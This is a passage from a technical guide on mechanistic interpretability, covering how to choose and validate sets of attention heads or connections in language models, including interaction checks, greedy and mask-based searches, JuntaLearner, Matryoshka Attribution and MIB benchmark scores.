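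### Deciding whether single-site scores are enough

A researcher who needs only one site that changes the output can confirm a candidate with a single exact test, without checking for interactions. Interactions matter when the researcher wants to rank sites, combine them, or claim that no others are involved. The following checks take a few minutes for the attention heads of GPT-2 small.

1. **Patch every site in both directions.** Use enough prompt pairs to average out the variation between prompts, and include some that differ in more than one detail. For 144 heads and 100 pairs, this takes 29,000 runs. If the two rankings disagree, shortlist the top sites from both.
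2. **Patch the shortlist together** and compare the result with the sum of the single effects. Do the same for a few random halves of the list, because positive and negative interactions can cancel in the total.
3. **Remove the strongest sites and retest all the others.** This step is necessary even if the shortlist looks additive, as the name movers did. Sites whose effect grows clearly join the list.
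4. **Patch all the rejected sites together, and then random groups of them.** A large effect means that the list is missing something, such as the two AND pairs that no single test can find, or that many small effects add up.

Single-site scores are good enough for that behavior and those prompts if the rankings agree, the joint effects are close to the sums, no effect grows, and the rejected sites have little effect. The gap between a joint effect and the sum should be smaller than the differences the researcher wants to interpret. An interaction of 0.05 doesn't matter when comparing heads with effects of 1.2 and 0.3, but it does when choosing between heads with effects of 0.11 and 0.10.

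If a check fails, the next step depends on the length of the shortlist. Twenty sites form only 190 pairs, and testing them all on 100 prompt pairs takes about three minutes. Testing every pair of the 144 heads takes almost three hours, and testing every pair of neurons is infeasible. For a longer list, a researcher can fit a regression on interactions or use a method such as JuntaLearner, which chooses a whole set instead of ranking single sites.

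## Choosing a whole set instead of ranking single sites

Most of the methods so far give each site a score, and the researcher then decides which sites to combine. The usual rule is to choose the k sites with the highest scores. If effects added up exactly, this would always give the best set of k sites, but interactions between sites can make that set a poor choice.

Suppose a researcher wants to find which two of five heads, A to E, lower the logit difference most when removed together. Removing only A lowers it by 1.0, only B by 0.9 and only C by 0.5, while removing only D or only E has no effect. A and B contribute to the same step, so once one is gone, removing the other lowers the logit difference little further. D and E are backups for each other. For every other pair, the individual effects add.

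| Pair | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| A and C | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| D and E | 0 | 2.0 |

A and B have the two highest scores but the smallest joint effect in the table. A search that starts with A and adds the head that most increases the damage would choose C. The best pair is D and E, which a search finds only if it tests them together. That pair doesn't include A, the best single head, so no single ranking gives the best set at every size.

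### Selection rules for existing scores

If the sites are connections, the k highest-scoring ones may not join into a working circuit. Hanna and colleagues therefore build the circuit greedily, starting from the output. They repeatedly add the highest-scoring connection that leads into a component already in the circuit, and at the end they discard anything still disconnected.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried to improve on this rule. The shared task used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a set of models and tasks for comparing circuit-finding methods. They took all their scores from EAP-IG and changed only how they selected connections, in three ways:

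- They recomputed the scores on 10 random resamples of the data and dropped connections whose scores were not reliably positive or negative. For name-picking in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the connections had a positive score on some samples and a negative one on others.
- They reserved a minimum share of the circuit for connections with positive scores. Ranking by absolute value alone can fill a circuit with connections that work against the right answer.
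- They replaced the greedy construction with *integer linear programming*, which finds the set with the highest total score among all sets that respect the size limit and leave no component without an input or an output.

The gains over the greedy rule were small. For each of MIB's two summary scores, Nikankin and colleagues chose the combination of changes that did best on validation data. On the test data, both combinations beat the greedy rule in four of six model-task pairs and lost in the other two. The largest gain was about 11%, the others were under 5%, and the largest loss was about 16%.

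Integer programming found sets with much higher total scores than the greedy rule did, but these sets were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores differ too much from the connections' true importance. Adding up scores also ignores interactions, so maximizing the total would choose A and B in the example above even if the single-site scores were perfect.

### Greedy search that tests growing sets

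Bair and colleagues' greedy search for math heads took interactions into account, because it retested the remaining heads after each removal. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used the same kind of search on the 384 attention heads of Pythia-410M. Their prompts contained 200 symbols, each either B or C. Changing from 50 Bs and 150 Cs to the reverse shifted the model's preference between two answer words, and they looked for the heads responsible for this shift.

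1. Rank all heads by how much their direct contribution to the answer changes, and keep the top 192.
2. Intervene on each of these heads separately, and keep the best 48.
3. Build a set of up to 12 heads greedily from these 48.

The score for a set is the average of two numbers, and a perfect set scores 1. One number is the share of the shift that disappears when the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero. The other measures how closely they can reproduce the shift by patching in the heads' average outputs from the opposite balance.

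Choosing 12 of the 48 heads this way requires evaluating 510 sets, whereas there are 70 billion possible sets of 12. The table compares the chosen set with sets of the same size taken from two single-head rankings.

| Order of the symbols | Heads | Greedy search | Ranked by direct contribution | Ranked by single-head patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
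| Alternating | 3 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Random | About 7 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Greedy search did better whenever the set had more than one head, but only modestly. Compared with the ranking by direct contribution, its sets reproduced the shift better and removed slightly less of it. Some lead was to be expected because the search maximizes the score used in the comparison. For every order except the random one, it also used the same prompts as the final evaluation.

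Greedy search comes with a guarantee under certain conditions. If adding a site never hurts, and helps less the more sites the set already has, the result is at least 63% as good as the best set of that size. Li and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the guaranteed share is

1 − e^(−γ)

Here γ is between 0 and 1, and is low when the joint gain from several sites is much larger than the sum of their separate gains. For D and E, the separate gains are zero and the joint gain is 2.0, so γ is 0 and the guarantee is useless. The proof also doesn't cover the score the search used, which sometimes fell when a head was added.

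### Learning the set by gradient descent

Another approach treats the choice of sites as a training problem. The model's own parameters stay fixed, and each site gets an adjustable weight between 0 and 1:

value used = weight × intact value + (1 − weight) × replacement value

A weight of 1 leaves the site alone and a weight of 0 replaces it completely. Together, the weights form a *mask*. Training uses the slopes from a backward pass to adjust the weights, so that the mask preserves the behavior with as few sites as possible. It recomputes the slopes after each adjustment, whereas attribution patching computes them only once, in an undisturbed run. A site's weight in a learned mask therefore depends on which other sites the mask currently keeps.

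Training can get stuck with many weights near 0.5, which doesn't define a set. A common remedy is to draw the weights at random from a *hard concrete* distribution and train the distribution's parameters instead. Each draw s starts between 0 and 1. The method stretches it to 1.2s − 0.1, then sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. A draw of 0.05 becomes 0 and a draw of 0.95 becomes 1, so many sites are fully replaced or fully intact during training.

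*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposed a different sampling scheme, which trains a probability for each connection. At a probability of 0.9, the connection stays intact in 85.5% of draws, is replaced in 5.5%, and gets a random weight in the remaining 9%, which provide the gradients for training. On the name-picking task in GPT-2 small, this scheme found a circuit of 385 connections, 52% fewer than the smallest ACDC circuit of similar quality.

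Researchers can train the replacement values along with the mask. Li and Janson replaced each component's output with the constant that did the least damage. ACDC and EAP can't search this way, because the best constants change with every candidate set. With 1,000 connections, the learned constants allowed circuits whose output had 32% lower KL divergence from the full model's than the best circuits with values patched from a corrupted prompt. A set's measured quality therefore depends on the replacement values as well as the sites.

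The best-known early method for choosing connections this way is Edge Pruning, from *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024). It worked on CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code, but this took 32 Nvidia H100 GPUs. EAP was faster on small datasets, and even very sparse circuits in large models could have hundreds of connections. Each run is also set to one circuit size, so comparing sizes means training again.

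A mask fits only the behavior it was trained on. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that removes connections one at a time, with faithfulness as the reward. The same agent found faithful circuits for twelve training behaviors and also worked on behaviors it had not been trained on, without a new search for each.

### Matryoshka Attribution: one ordering for all sizes

In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, introduced a mask method that produces circuits of every size from one training run. Each site has a score, initially 0, and every training step works as follows:

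1. Draw a random budget k between 1 and the number of sites minus 1.
2. Turn the scores into weights that add up to k.
3. Run the clean prompt with every site partly replaced according to its weight.
4. Adjust the scores to increase the logit difference.

In step 2, the method adds the same number c to all scores and applies the sigmoid function, choosing c so that the weights have the right total. This is a *soft top-k mask*, because it favors the k highest scores without completely excluding the rest. For three sites with scores of 2, 0 and −2, it gives these weights:

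| Budget | c | First site | Second site | Third site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.11 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 2 | +1.11 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

A larger budget raises all the weights without changing their order. After training, the circuit of size k consists of the k sites with the highest scores, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

The best sets of different sizes don't have to be nested, as the five heads showed, but this may not matter much in practice. Arora and colleagues trained two older mask methods separately for a range of sizes. On average, a larger set contained 97% of the sites in a smaller one with one method, and 90% with the other.

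The method is closely related to integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG. At the first step all scores are equal, so every site has the same weight, k divided by the number of sites. The method therefore measures the first slopes in a network partway between fully replaced and fully intact, and choosing k at random picks a random point on that path. Arora and colleagues prove that under plain gradient descent, the expected first update is a form of integrated gradients that gives more weight to the middle of the path and subtracts the average over all sites. After that the scores differ, so the method measures each slope with the low-scoring sites mostly replaced.

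The later steps raise the score a lot. With heads and MLP layers as sites, the method averaged 2.06 on MIB's main score, where higher is better. A version with almost no learning scored 0.74 lower, about the same as integrated gradients. Exact noising of one site at a time scored 0.92 lower than the full method. Training took 500 backward passes per task, while the exact tests took 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes.

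Matryoshka Attribution led the official MIB leaderboard with connections as sites, averaging 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The lead is less impressive than it sounds because the score is essentially faithfulness averaged over circuit sizes, so a circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favor the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Training encourages this because it raises the logit difference without limit, and so tends to leave out sites such as the negative name movers. On a second measure, which gives higher scores to small circuits that still favor the right answer, the method was slightly better than integrated gradients for some kinds of site and slightly worse for others.

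Its rankings do agree with other evidence. On several arithmetic tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, it ranked heads L15H13 and L16H21 highly, and Bair and colleagues found the same two heads with compressed sensing.

### JuntaLearner: shrinking sets and pinned backups

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) introduced JuntaLearner, which looks for the sets of sites whose removal does the most damage. It has two ways of preventing backups from hiding a site's effect.

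One option is to patch the site and its backups together. The other is to *pin* sites downstream of the patch, holding them at their values from the clean run so that they can't compensate. In the name-picking circuit, patching the name movers as a group had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. With pinning, the effects were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

Nobody knows in advance which sites to patch together or which to pin. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore define a *witness-integrated set effect* (WISE), the average effect over many random choices of both. "Witness" is a term from the philosophy of causation for a factor that one holds fixed to reveal a hidden cause. Estimating this average separately for every site would take too many runs in a large model, so JuntaLearner learns which sets to sample:

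1. Give every head a score of 0.
2. Add random noise to the scores and choose the k heads with the highest totals. Heads with higher scores are more likely to make the set.
3. Optionally, pin some or all of the heads downstream.
4. Patch the whole set with corrupted values and measure the drop in the logit difference.
5. Adjust the scores so that sets with larger drops become more likely.
6. When the top heads stop changing or the steps for this size run out, continue with a smaller k.

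The default set sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 for GPT-2 small, and 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7 for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads. Large sets can reveal effects that appear only when several heads are missing, and smaller sets help separate the important heads from the rest. Each head is either fully patched or left alone, unlike in Matryoshka Attribution. The method uses a smooth approximation of the selection only to calculate the slopes.

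The final ranking adds up the slopes from all training steps, with a cap on each step's contribution. The scores at the end of training would be less suitable for ranking, because the training algorithm rescales its updates, so a head with a small but steady effect can score as high as a much more important one.

### The comparison on fifteen model-task pairs

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured faithfulness, removal effect, and a *net* score, which is the removal effect minus the average damage to other tasks. The averages in the table give more weight to small circuits, and higher values are better.

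| Method | Removal effect | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact single-head patching | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner performs about as well as exact patching of one head at a time. The tuned version does better, but part of its lead is due to chance because it uses the best of 24 to 76 configurations for each model, task and measure.

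Ranking heads by signed rather than absolute effect is a much simpler choice, and it made a bigger difference. The exact patching in the table uses signed effects, which puts the heads that help the task most at the top. Ranking the same effects by absolute value lowered the three scores to 0.56, 0.50 and 0.40, because heads that work against the right answer then rank highly too. A researcher who wants to disable a behavior should therefore check the signs before trying a more complicated method.

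The evidence that the method's two main ideas help is also weak. Vaidyanathan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their training runs to estimate how much each setting contributed. Shrinking the sets gave better results than training on single heads for every model and measure, but each of these nine differences was smaller than its margin of uncertainty (one standard deviation). Pinning all the downstream heads lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Qwen3 it raised the net score but lowered the other two. None of the default settings uses pinning. One likely reason for the poor results is that pinning trains the method for a situation that doesn't occur in the final tests, where all other heads respond normally.

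JuntaLearner's clearest advantage is its speed on large models. On Llama 3.1 8B, it trained in 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while exact patching took 97 minutes. JuntaLearner runs a fixed number of training steps, however many heads there are. On the two smaller models, it was 2 to 8 times slower than exact patching, which took seconds to minutes. These times don't include the search for good settings.

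### Keeping a behavior or removing it

Matryoshka Attribution trains a set for faithfulness, while JuntaLearner trains one for removal effect. The best sets for these two goals can differ even in a simple network. If a behavior needs site C and at least one of A and B, the smallest set that preserves it is C with either A or B, while the smallest set whose removal destroys it is C alone.

The results reflect this difference. Matryoshka Attribution was more faithful than JuntaLearner's default version in 8 of the 15 model-task pairs, but JuntaLearner had the larger removal effect in 12 and the better net score in 13. On twelve MIB pairs, an untuned JuntaLearner again did better on removal and net score. The better method for keeping the behavior depended on whether the summary score rewarded or penalized circuits that exceed the full model.

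Training JuntaLearner only on the effect of removing the set worked at least as well as training it on the effects of both removing and restoring the set. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried combining the two effects by adding them, and also by using a score that is high only if both are large.

The method should therefore depend on what the researcher wants to do with the set. If the goal is to explain how a model produces an answer, or to extract a smaller network that still produces it, it makes sense to train the set to keep the behavior. The training objective should then reward matching the full model, for instance by minimizing the KL divergence between their outputs, as Edge Pruning does, because maximizing the logit difference favors circuits whose logit difference is larger than the full model's.

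A set meant to disable a behavior should be trained for removal and then tested on other tasks, because it can have a large removal effect simply by containing heads that almost every task depends on. On Qwen3, EAP-IG damaged the target task about as much as the best methods did on four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three tasks, meaning that it damaged the other tasks more than the target.

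For the attention heads of a small model, exact patching with signed effects is simpler than JuntaLearner or Matryoshka Attribution, and in this comparison it did about as well as JuntaLearner. Learned sets are more useful when there are too many sites to test one by one. For neurons and connections, Matryoshka Attribution is better tested, because JuntaLearner's main experiments covered only attention heads.

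## Checking the chosen sites

Every search returns a set of sites, even when none of them matters, so a researcher has to test the set before relying on it. The tests should use exact interventions, even if the search used estimates. They should measure both what the chosen set does and how much the search could have missed.

### Three scores for one set

Faithfulness follows the formula given earlier. Vaidyanathan and colleagues put the removal effect on the same scale:

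removal effect = (score of the intact model − score with the set patched) / (score of the intact model − score with all candidate sites patched)

Damage to another task is the removal effect measured while the model does that task. The net score is the removal effect on the target task, capped at 1, minus the average damage to the other tasks. The removal effect can exceed 1, as it did in the earlier experiment where patching the 26 name-picking heads did more damage than patching all 144 (4.75 / 3.68 = 1.29). A negative effect on another task counts as 0, so that improving one task can't offset damage to another.

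In a small example, a network gives the right answer if sites A and B both work, or if C and D both work. A second task depends only on D.

| Set | Faithfulness | Removal effect | Damage to the second task | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B, D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A and B together can produce the answer, but they aren't necessary because C and D together can too. Removing A and C breaks both routes, even though A and C can't produce the answer together. The set A, B, D does well on the first two scores but is still a bad choice for disabling the behavior, because removing it also destroys performance on the second task.

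All these scores depend on the replacement values. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that the published name-picking circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 when they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, but 0.64 when they used values from single sentences with three different names. Seth and colleagues warn that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods, so two sets can be compared only under the same ablation.

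The result for a set of connections also depends on which connections stay intact. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. The stricter method is the right test of a claim about particular connections.

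### Held-out prompts and random controls

A search tends to pick sites that happened to look good on the prompts used in the search, so the final scores should come from different prompts. Tuning a threshold or a set size requires a third group. For example, Makou and colleagues used 1,050 prompts to find each circuit, 225 to choose the threshold, and 225 for the final test.

The test group can easily be too small. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured removal effects on a public benchmark, some multiple-choice tasks had only 17 test pairs. If the variation between prompts were as large as Méloux and colleagues measured, an average over 17 pairs would typically be off by about 12%.

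A high score also means little without knowing how well an arbitrary set would do. A natural comparison is with random sets that have the same number of sites in every layer as the chosen set. This controls for both size and depth. Patching more sites usually does more damage, and late heads can write the answer directly, while a change to an early head passes through many later components. If the chosen set were no better than these random sets, it would have only about a 1 in 101 chance of beating every one of 100 such sets.

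Makou and colleagues compared each of their circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit beat all 100. This is a fairly easy test because they didn't match the random sets for depth or require the connections in them to join up, and scattered connections rarely form a path from input to output.

Zhang and colleagues ran a more demanding comparison. They added heads to the name-picking circuit to capture more of the model's mistakes, and the share it reproduced rose from 14% to 75%. Random extensions with a matching structure reached 17% to 41%, with a median of 29%. Adding almost any heads therefore helped somewhat, and only the improvement beyond that of the random extensions is evidence for the particular heads they chose.

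### A limit on what the screen missed

Testing a random sample of the rejected sites puts an upper limit on how many important ones the screen could have missed. Kramár and colleagues developed a test that instead puts an upper limit on the largest missed effect. The researcher sets aside the sites with the highest estimated effects, then patches random subsets of the rest, including each site with a small probability, such as 3%. The random-subset scores described earlier then give an upper limit on the size of each rejected site's effect, and the largest of these limits applies to them all.

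The limit for one site is

upper limit = |score| + t × √(s₁² / n₁ + s₂² / n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs with and without the site, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the results in those runs. The factor t comes from Welch's t-test, a standard way to compare the averages of two groups with unequal variances. In the following example, t is about 1.67 for 95% confidence.

Suppose a researcher has chosen 26 heads in GPT-2 small and runs 2,000 tests on random subsets of the other 118. If each head has a 3% chance of being in a subset, it will be in about 60 of them. If the results have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of each head's score is about 0.013. If the largest score is 0.035, the upper limit is 0.035 + 1.67 × 0.013 = 0.057. The researcher can then be 95% confident that none of the 118 rejected heads changes the logit difference by more than 0.057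 on average.

Testing many sites doesn't require a stricter confidence level here. The overall limit can be too low only if the limit for the site with the largest true effect is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. But noise keeps the overall limit from getting very small. If none of the 118 heads had any effect, the largest score would still be about 0.035 by chance. Halving the limit takes about four times as many runs.

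The 2,000 runs take 20 seconds at a hundred runs a second. Patching the 118 heads one by one on 100 prompt pairs would take 11,800 runs. For a single prompt pair, however, 118 exact tests are quicker than the 2,000 runs and leave no uncertainty.

Kramár and colleagues tried the test on the sites outside AtP*'s top 1,024, with confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. In one example, the test found the largest missed site fairly early. In another, there was no large missed site, and the limit kept falling as they added runs.

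The result holds only under several assumptions:

- **Effects roughly add.** Interactions bias the scores and can hide a real effect. If a head has an effect of 0.10 alone but its interactions with the other rejected heads total −3.3, its expected score at 3% is 0.10 − 0.03 × 3.3, or almost zero.
- **The results are roughly normally distributed and not skewed.** Kramár and colleagues found that this was usually true. They suggest a bootstrap test, which resamples the observed results, as a slower but possibly more reliable alternative.
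- **The chosen set keeps working.** Backups for the chosen sites stay hidden because the test never disturbs those sites. Repeating it with the chosen set patched in every run would give a limit for the backups too.
- **Only average single-site effects matter.** The limit says nothing about a site that matters on just a few prompts, or about the sum of many small effects. If 118 heads each had an effect of 0.05 and the effects added up, they would total 5.9, more than the whole logit difference. A faithfulness test covers this case because it patches all the rejected sites together.

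### MIB and its two summaries

Most methods produce a ranking rather than a single set, so a comparison has to cover circuits of many sizes. MIB, the interpretability benchmark introduced earlier, does this for 12 model-task pairs. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The six tasks are name-picking, addition, subtraction, a synthetic multiple-choice task, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

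For each ranking, MIB measures the faithfulness of circuits that keep 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the sites. Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve, which MIB summarizes in two ways. *CPR* (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. *CMD* (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and a constant faithfulness of 1, and lower is better. Arora and colleagues give the formula for CPR, which joins neighboring points with straight lines:

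CPR = sum over neighboring sizes of (larger size − smaller size) × (average of their two faithfulness scores)

The two summaries treat *overshoot* (a faithfulness above 1) in opposite ways. Suppose one method's circuits match the model at every size, and another method's circuits have a faithfulness of 3 at every size up to 50%.

| Circuits | CPR | CMD | 1 − CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the model at every size | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
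| Faithfulness of 3 up to 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The second method ranks far higher on CPR and far lower on CMD. The same difference appears in practice between Matryoshka Attribution, which leads on CPR, and JuntaLearner. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared Matryoshka Attribution's published circuits with JuntaLearner's on MIB's public test prompts, using heads, MLP layers and the input as sites. They summed 1 − CMD over the 12 pairs, so a perfect method would score 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution scored 1.0. Most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead on CPR came from overshoot.

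The JuntaLearner result comes from a single run per pair without tuning on each task, but the gap seems too large to be noise. It doesn't show that JuntaLearner is better at every size, because both MIB summaries weight each size interval by its width. Sizes from 20% to 100% make up 80% of the score, and sizes below 1% make up less than 1%. Arora and colleagues themselves criticize CPR for this weighting and for having no upper limit. They point out that even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because its faithfulness must rise to 1 as the circuit grows from half the sites to all of them.

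Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore propose a third summary, the *circuit recognition score*, which counts any faithfulness above 1 as 1 and gives each doubling of the circuit's size about the same weight. In one of their examples, a curve that rises early scores 0.76, while one that stays at zero until about 1% and then overshoots scores 0.59. The late curve does slightly better on both CPR and CMD. On MIB, Matryoshka Attribution does better for faithfulness under the new score because its average curve rises earlier.

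Matryoshka Attribution is therefore a reasonable choice for a researcher who wants a small set that still favors the right answer, but the evidence for JuntaLearner is better if the goal is a circuit that behaves like the model. Checking the curve at the size the researcher intends to use is safer than relying on any of these averages.

### Many circuits for one behavior

More than one set can pass all these tests. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternative sets in GPT-2. They trained a mask to select a few connections that would be enough to produce the right answer, and without which the rest of the network would fail. They then trained a second mask with an added penalty for reusing connections from the first. In their tests, they set the contribution of every connection outside the circuit to zero.

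On name-picking, this produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both 100% accurate. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appeared in either. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits were 91% to 100% accurate and overlapped by 5% to 11%.

They also ran the search 20 times for each task. On name-picking, the 20 circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy but shared only 11 connections. When the runs had no overlap penalty and differed only in their random starting values, the circuits shared 20 connections, so the penalty explains little of the variety. But requiring a connection to appear in all 20 circuits is a very strict test of a common core. A connection that each run had a 90% chance of selecting would appear in all 20 only 12% of the time.

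The alternative circuits are not independent copies of the mechanism. Removing the first circuit left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, but accuracy fell to 46%, about chance. The 96 shared connections may be essential, or other connections may interfere.

Chen and colleagues tested subsets of the 11 shared connections and found a circuit of three that picks the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to the value of head L10H7, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which suggests how the circuit could work. The head presumably attends to all words equally, because nothing feeds its query and key. It would then lower the score of the repeated name twice and of the other name once, leaving the other name, the right answer, ahead. If so, the circuit solves the task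 by a shortcut that the intact model doesn't use, because in the intact model the head's attention depends on the sentence.

Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is surprising because the three form a single chain, so removing one already breaks it. The extra damage from removing a second must come through the components' other connections.

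Established search methods also gave varying circuits. ACDC's circuit changed when Chen and colleagues shuffled the order of heads within each layer, and EAP's changed when they replaced only the names in the sentences. Edge Pruning was more consistent when its circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution instead of just giving the right answer. The lowest overlap between any two of its name-picking circuits was 34% with the stricter goal and 6% with the looser one. Part of the variation therefore comes from the looser goal, because more circuits can pick the right name than can reproduce everything the model predicts.

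### One mechanism behind different circuits

The 75 copying circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted from five Pythia models show how circuits with different connections can do the same computation. For each model, the researchers ran three searches on each of four ranges of word frequency and three on a mixture.

Circuits from different frequency ranges overlapped by 37% to 76% on average, depending on the model. Circuits from repeated searches on the same range overlapped by only 1 to 3 percentage points more, so most of the apparent difference between ranges was variation between runs. Connections that appeared in most of the five conditions retained at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Connections found in only one condition retained none of that performance by themselves and rarely reappeared when the search was repeated.

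Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect separate mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another. In six models where direct ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, the tests detected two mechanisms. This makes the negative result for word frequency much more convincing. That result still doesn't rule out differences within a component or between token positions, because their circuits treat each connection as one unit across all positions.

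Chen and colleagues found almost no common core, but they were looking for something different. They searched for circuits that work with everything else set to zero, and counted only connections found in all 20 circuits. Makou and colleagues instead set everything else to values from corrupted prompts, and counted connections found in most conditions. The connections they found in all five conditions retained only 14% to 71% of the circuits' accuracy, with the lowest share in the largest model.

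### Mistakes that circuits don't reproduce

If a circuit explains a model's behavior, it should also reproduce the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100,000 name-picking sentences, including 884 in which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name. Using mean ablation, they compared the model's choices with those of the published circuit and of circuits found by ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning.

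The circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The published circuit reproduced 15.2% of the mistakes, fewer than a coin toss would, because it nearly always picked the right name. That circuit still agreed with the model on about 98.8% of all sentences, so an overall average hides how rarely it reproduced the mistakes.

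Mistakes tend to be close calls, so small differences between the circuit and the model could flip them more easily. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing mistakes with correct answers that were equally close. The gap shrank or disappeared on several science-question tasks but remained in every name-picking comparison. The rarity of mistakes doesn't fully explain the gap either. Gemma-2 2B got 38% of the prompts used for the search wrong on the hard science questions, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80% of the model's correct answers and only 54% of its wrong ones.

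The missing heads carried real information. Zhang and colleagues extended the published circuit by restoring heads at particular words, using 63 combinations of head and position. On new sentences, the extended circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's 225 mistakes, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Shifting the scores toward the repeated name instead, with the same loss of correct answers, reproduced only 20% of the mistakes.

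Many of the recovered mistakes depended on the object in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read from the object, such as "bone", with what they read from "snack", and the circuit switched back to the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. Much of the object's influence passed through the S-inhibition heads, which were already in the published circuit. That circuit therefore describes how GPT-2 small usually finds the name but leaves out inputs that sometimes lead it to the wrong one.

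Not every circuit fails this way. On a task of completing Python documentation, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69% of the model's mistakes and 66% of its correct answers. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on mistakes and on correct answers separately, at several circuit sizes, and counting a mistake as reproduced only if the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

### When two selections disagree

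Before comparing two methods, it helps to know how much each method's results vary when the data is resampled. The evidence on EAP-IG is mixed. In the earlier study by Méloux and colleagues, which used EAP-IG, resampling gave circuits with an average overlap of 56%. For two circuits of equal size, that means each contains about 72% of the other's connections. Seth and colleagues, however, describe circuits from EAP-IG and related methods as highly stable under resampling. The difference may come from the units or cutoffs used, since the highest-ranked sites usually change less than those near the cutoff. A researcher can find out how stable the results are for a particular task by repeating the search on several random resamples of the prompts.

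If two methods disagree no more than repeated runs of one method do, their disagreement isn't evidence that they found different things. A larger disagreement can come from different ablations, output measures or set sizes, and it doesn't mean that either set is bad. For example, compressed sensing found only a third of the sweep's top five math heads on average, but ablating the heads it chose did similar damage.

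If two methods choose different sets of sites and both sets pass the same test, neither set is unique. A site that appears in only one of them isn't necessary for passing the test, and a site missing from a set may still matter. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they tend to miss the same sites. For example, two methods that score sites one at a time in the intact model can both miss the same backups.

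A few more interventions can narrow down why the two sets differ. The researcher can test each set on the other's prompts, keep only the sites they share, and remove the two sets separately and together. If the shared sites preserve nearly all of the behavior, the differences between the sets matter little. If removing either set alone does little damage but removing both destroys the behavior, each set can probably compensate for the loss of the other.

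When the variation comes mainly from repeated runs, combining the runs can also improve the selection. Makou and colleagues kept only the connections that most of their repeated searches selected, and the resulting circuits were about 5 percentage points more accurate.

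## Choosing where to make an expensive or permanent change

When a test takes one forward pass, choosing the wrong site wastes almost no time. In a laboratory, testing a single gene may take weeks, so researchers can often try only a small share of the candidates. Some changes, such as removing tissue from a patient, cannot be undone.

An expensive test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. Suppose site A has a 70% chance of being the right target, site B has a 30% chance, and operating on the wrong one wastes $100,000. Choosing A without a test loses $30,000 on average, so a test that always identifies the right site is worth up to $30,000. If A's chance were 97%, the same test would be worth at most $3,000.

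### Choosing the next test from earlier results

Biologists use CRISPR, a technique for altering chosen genes, to find out which genes affect some property of a cell. They call such a gene a *hit*. If they can't test every gene, they can test genes in rounds, using the results of each round to choose genes for the next.

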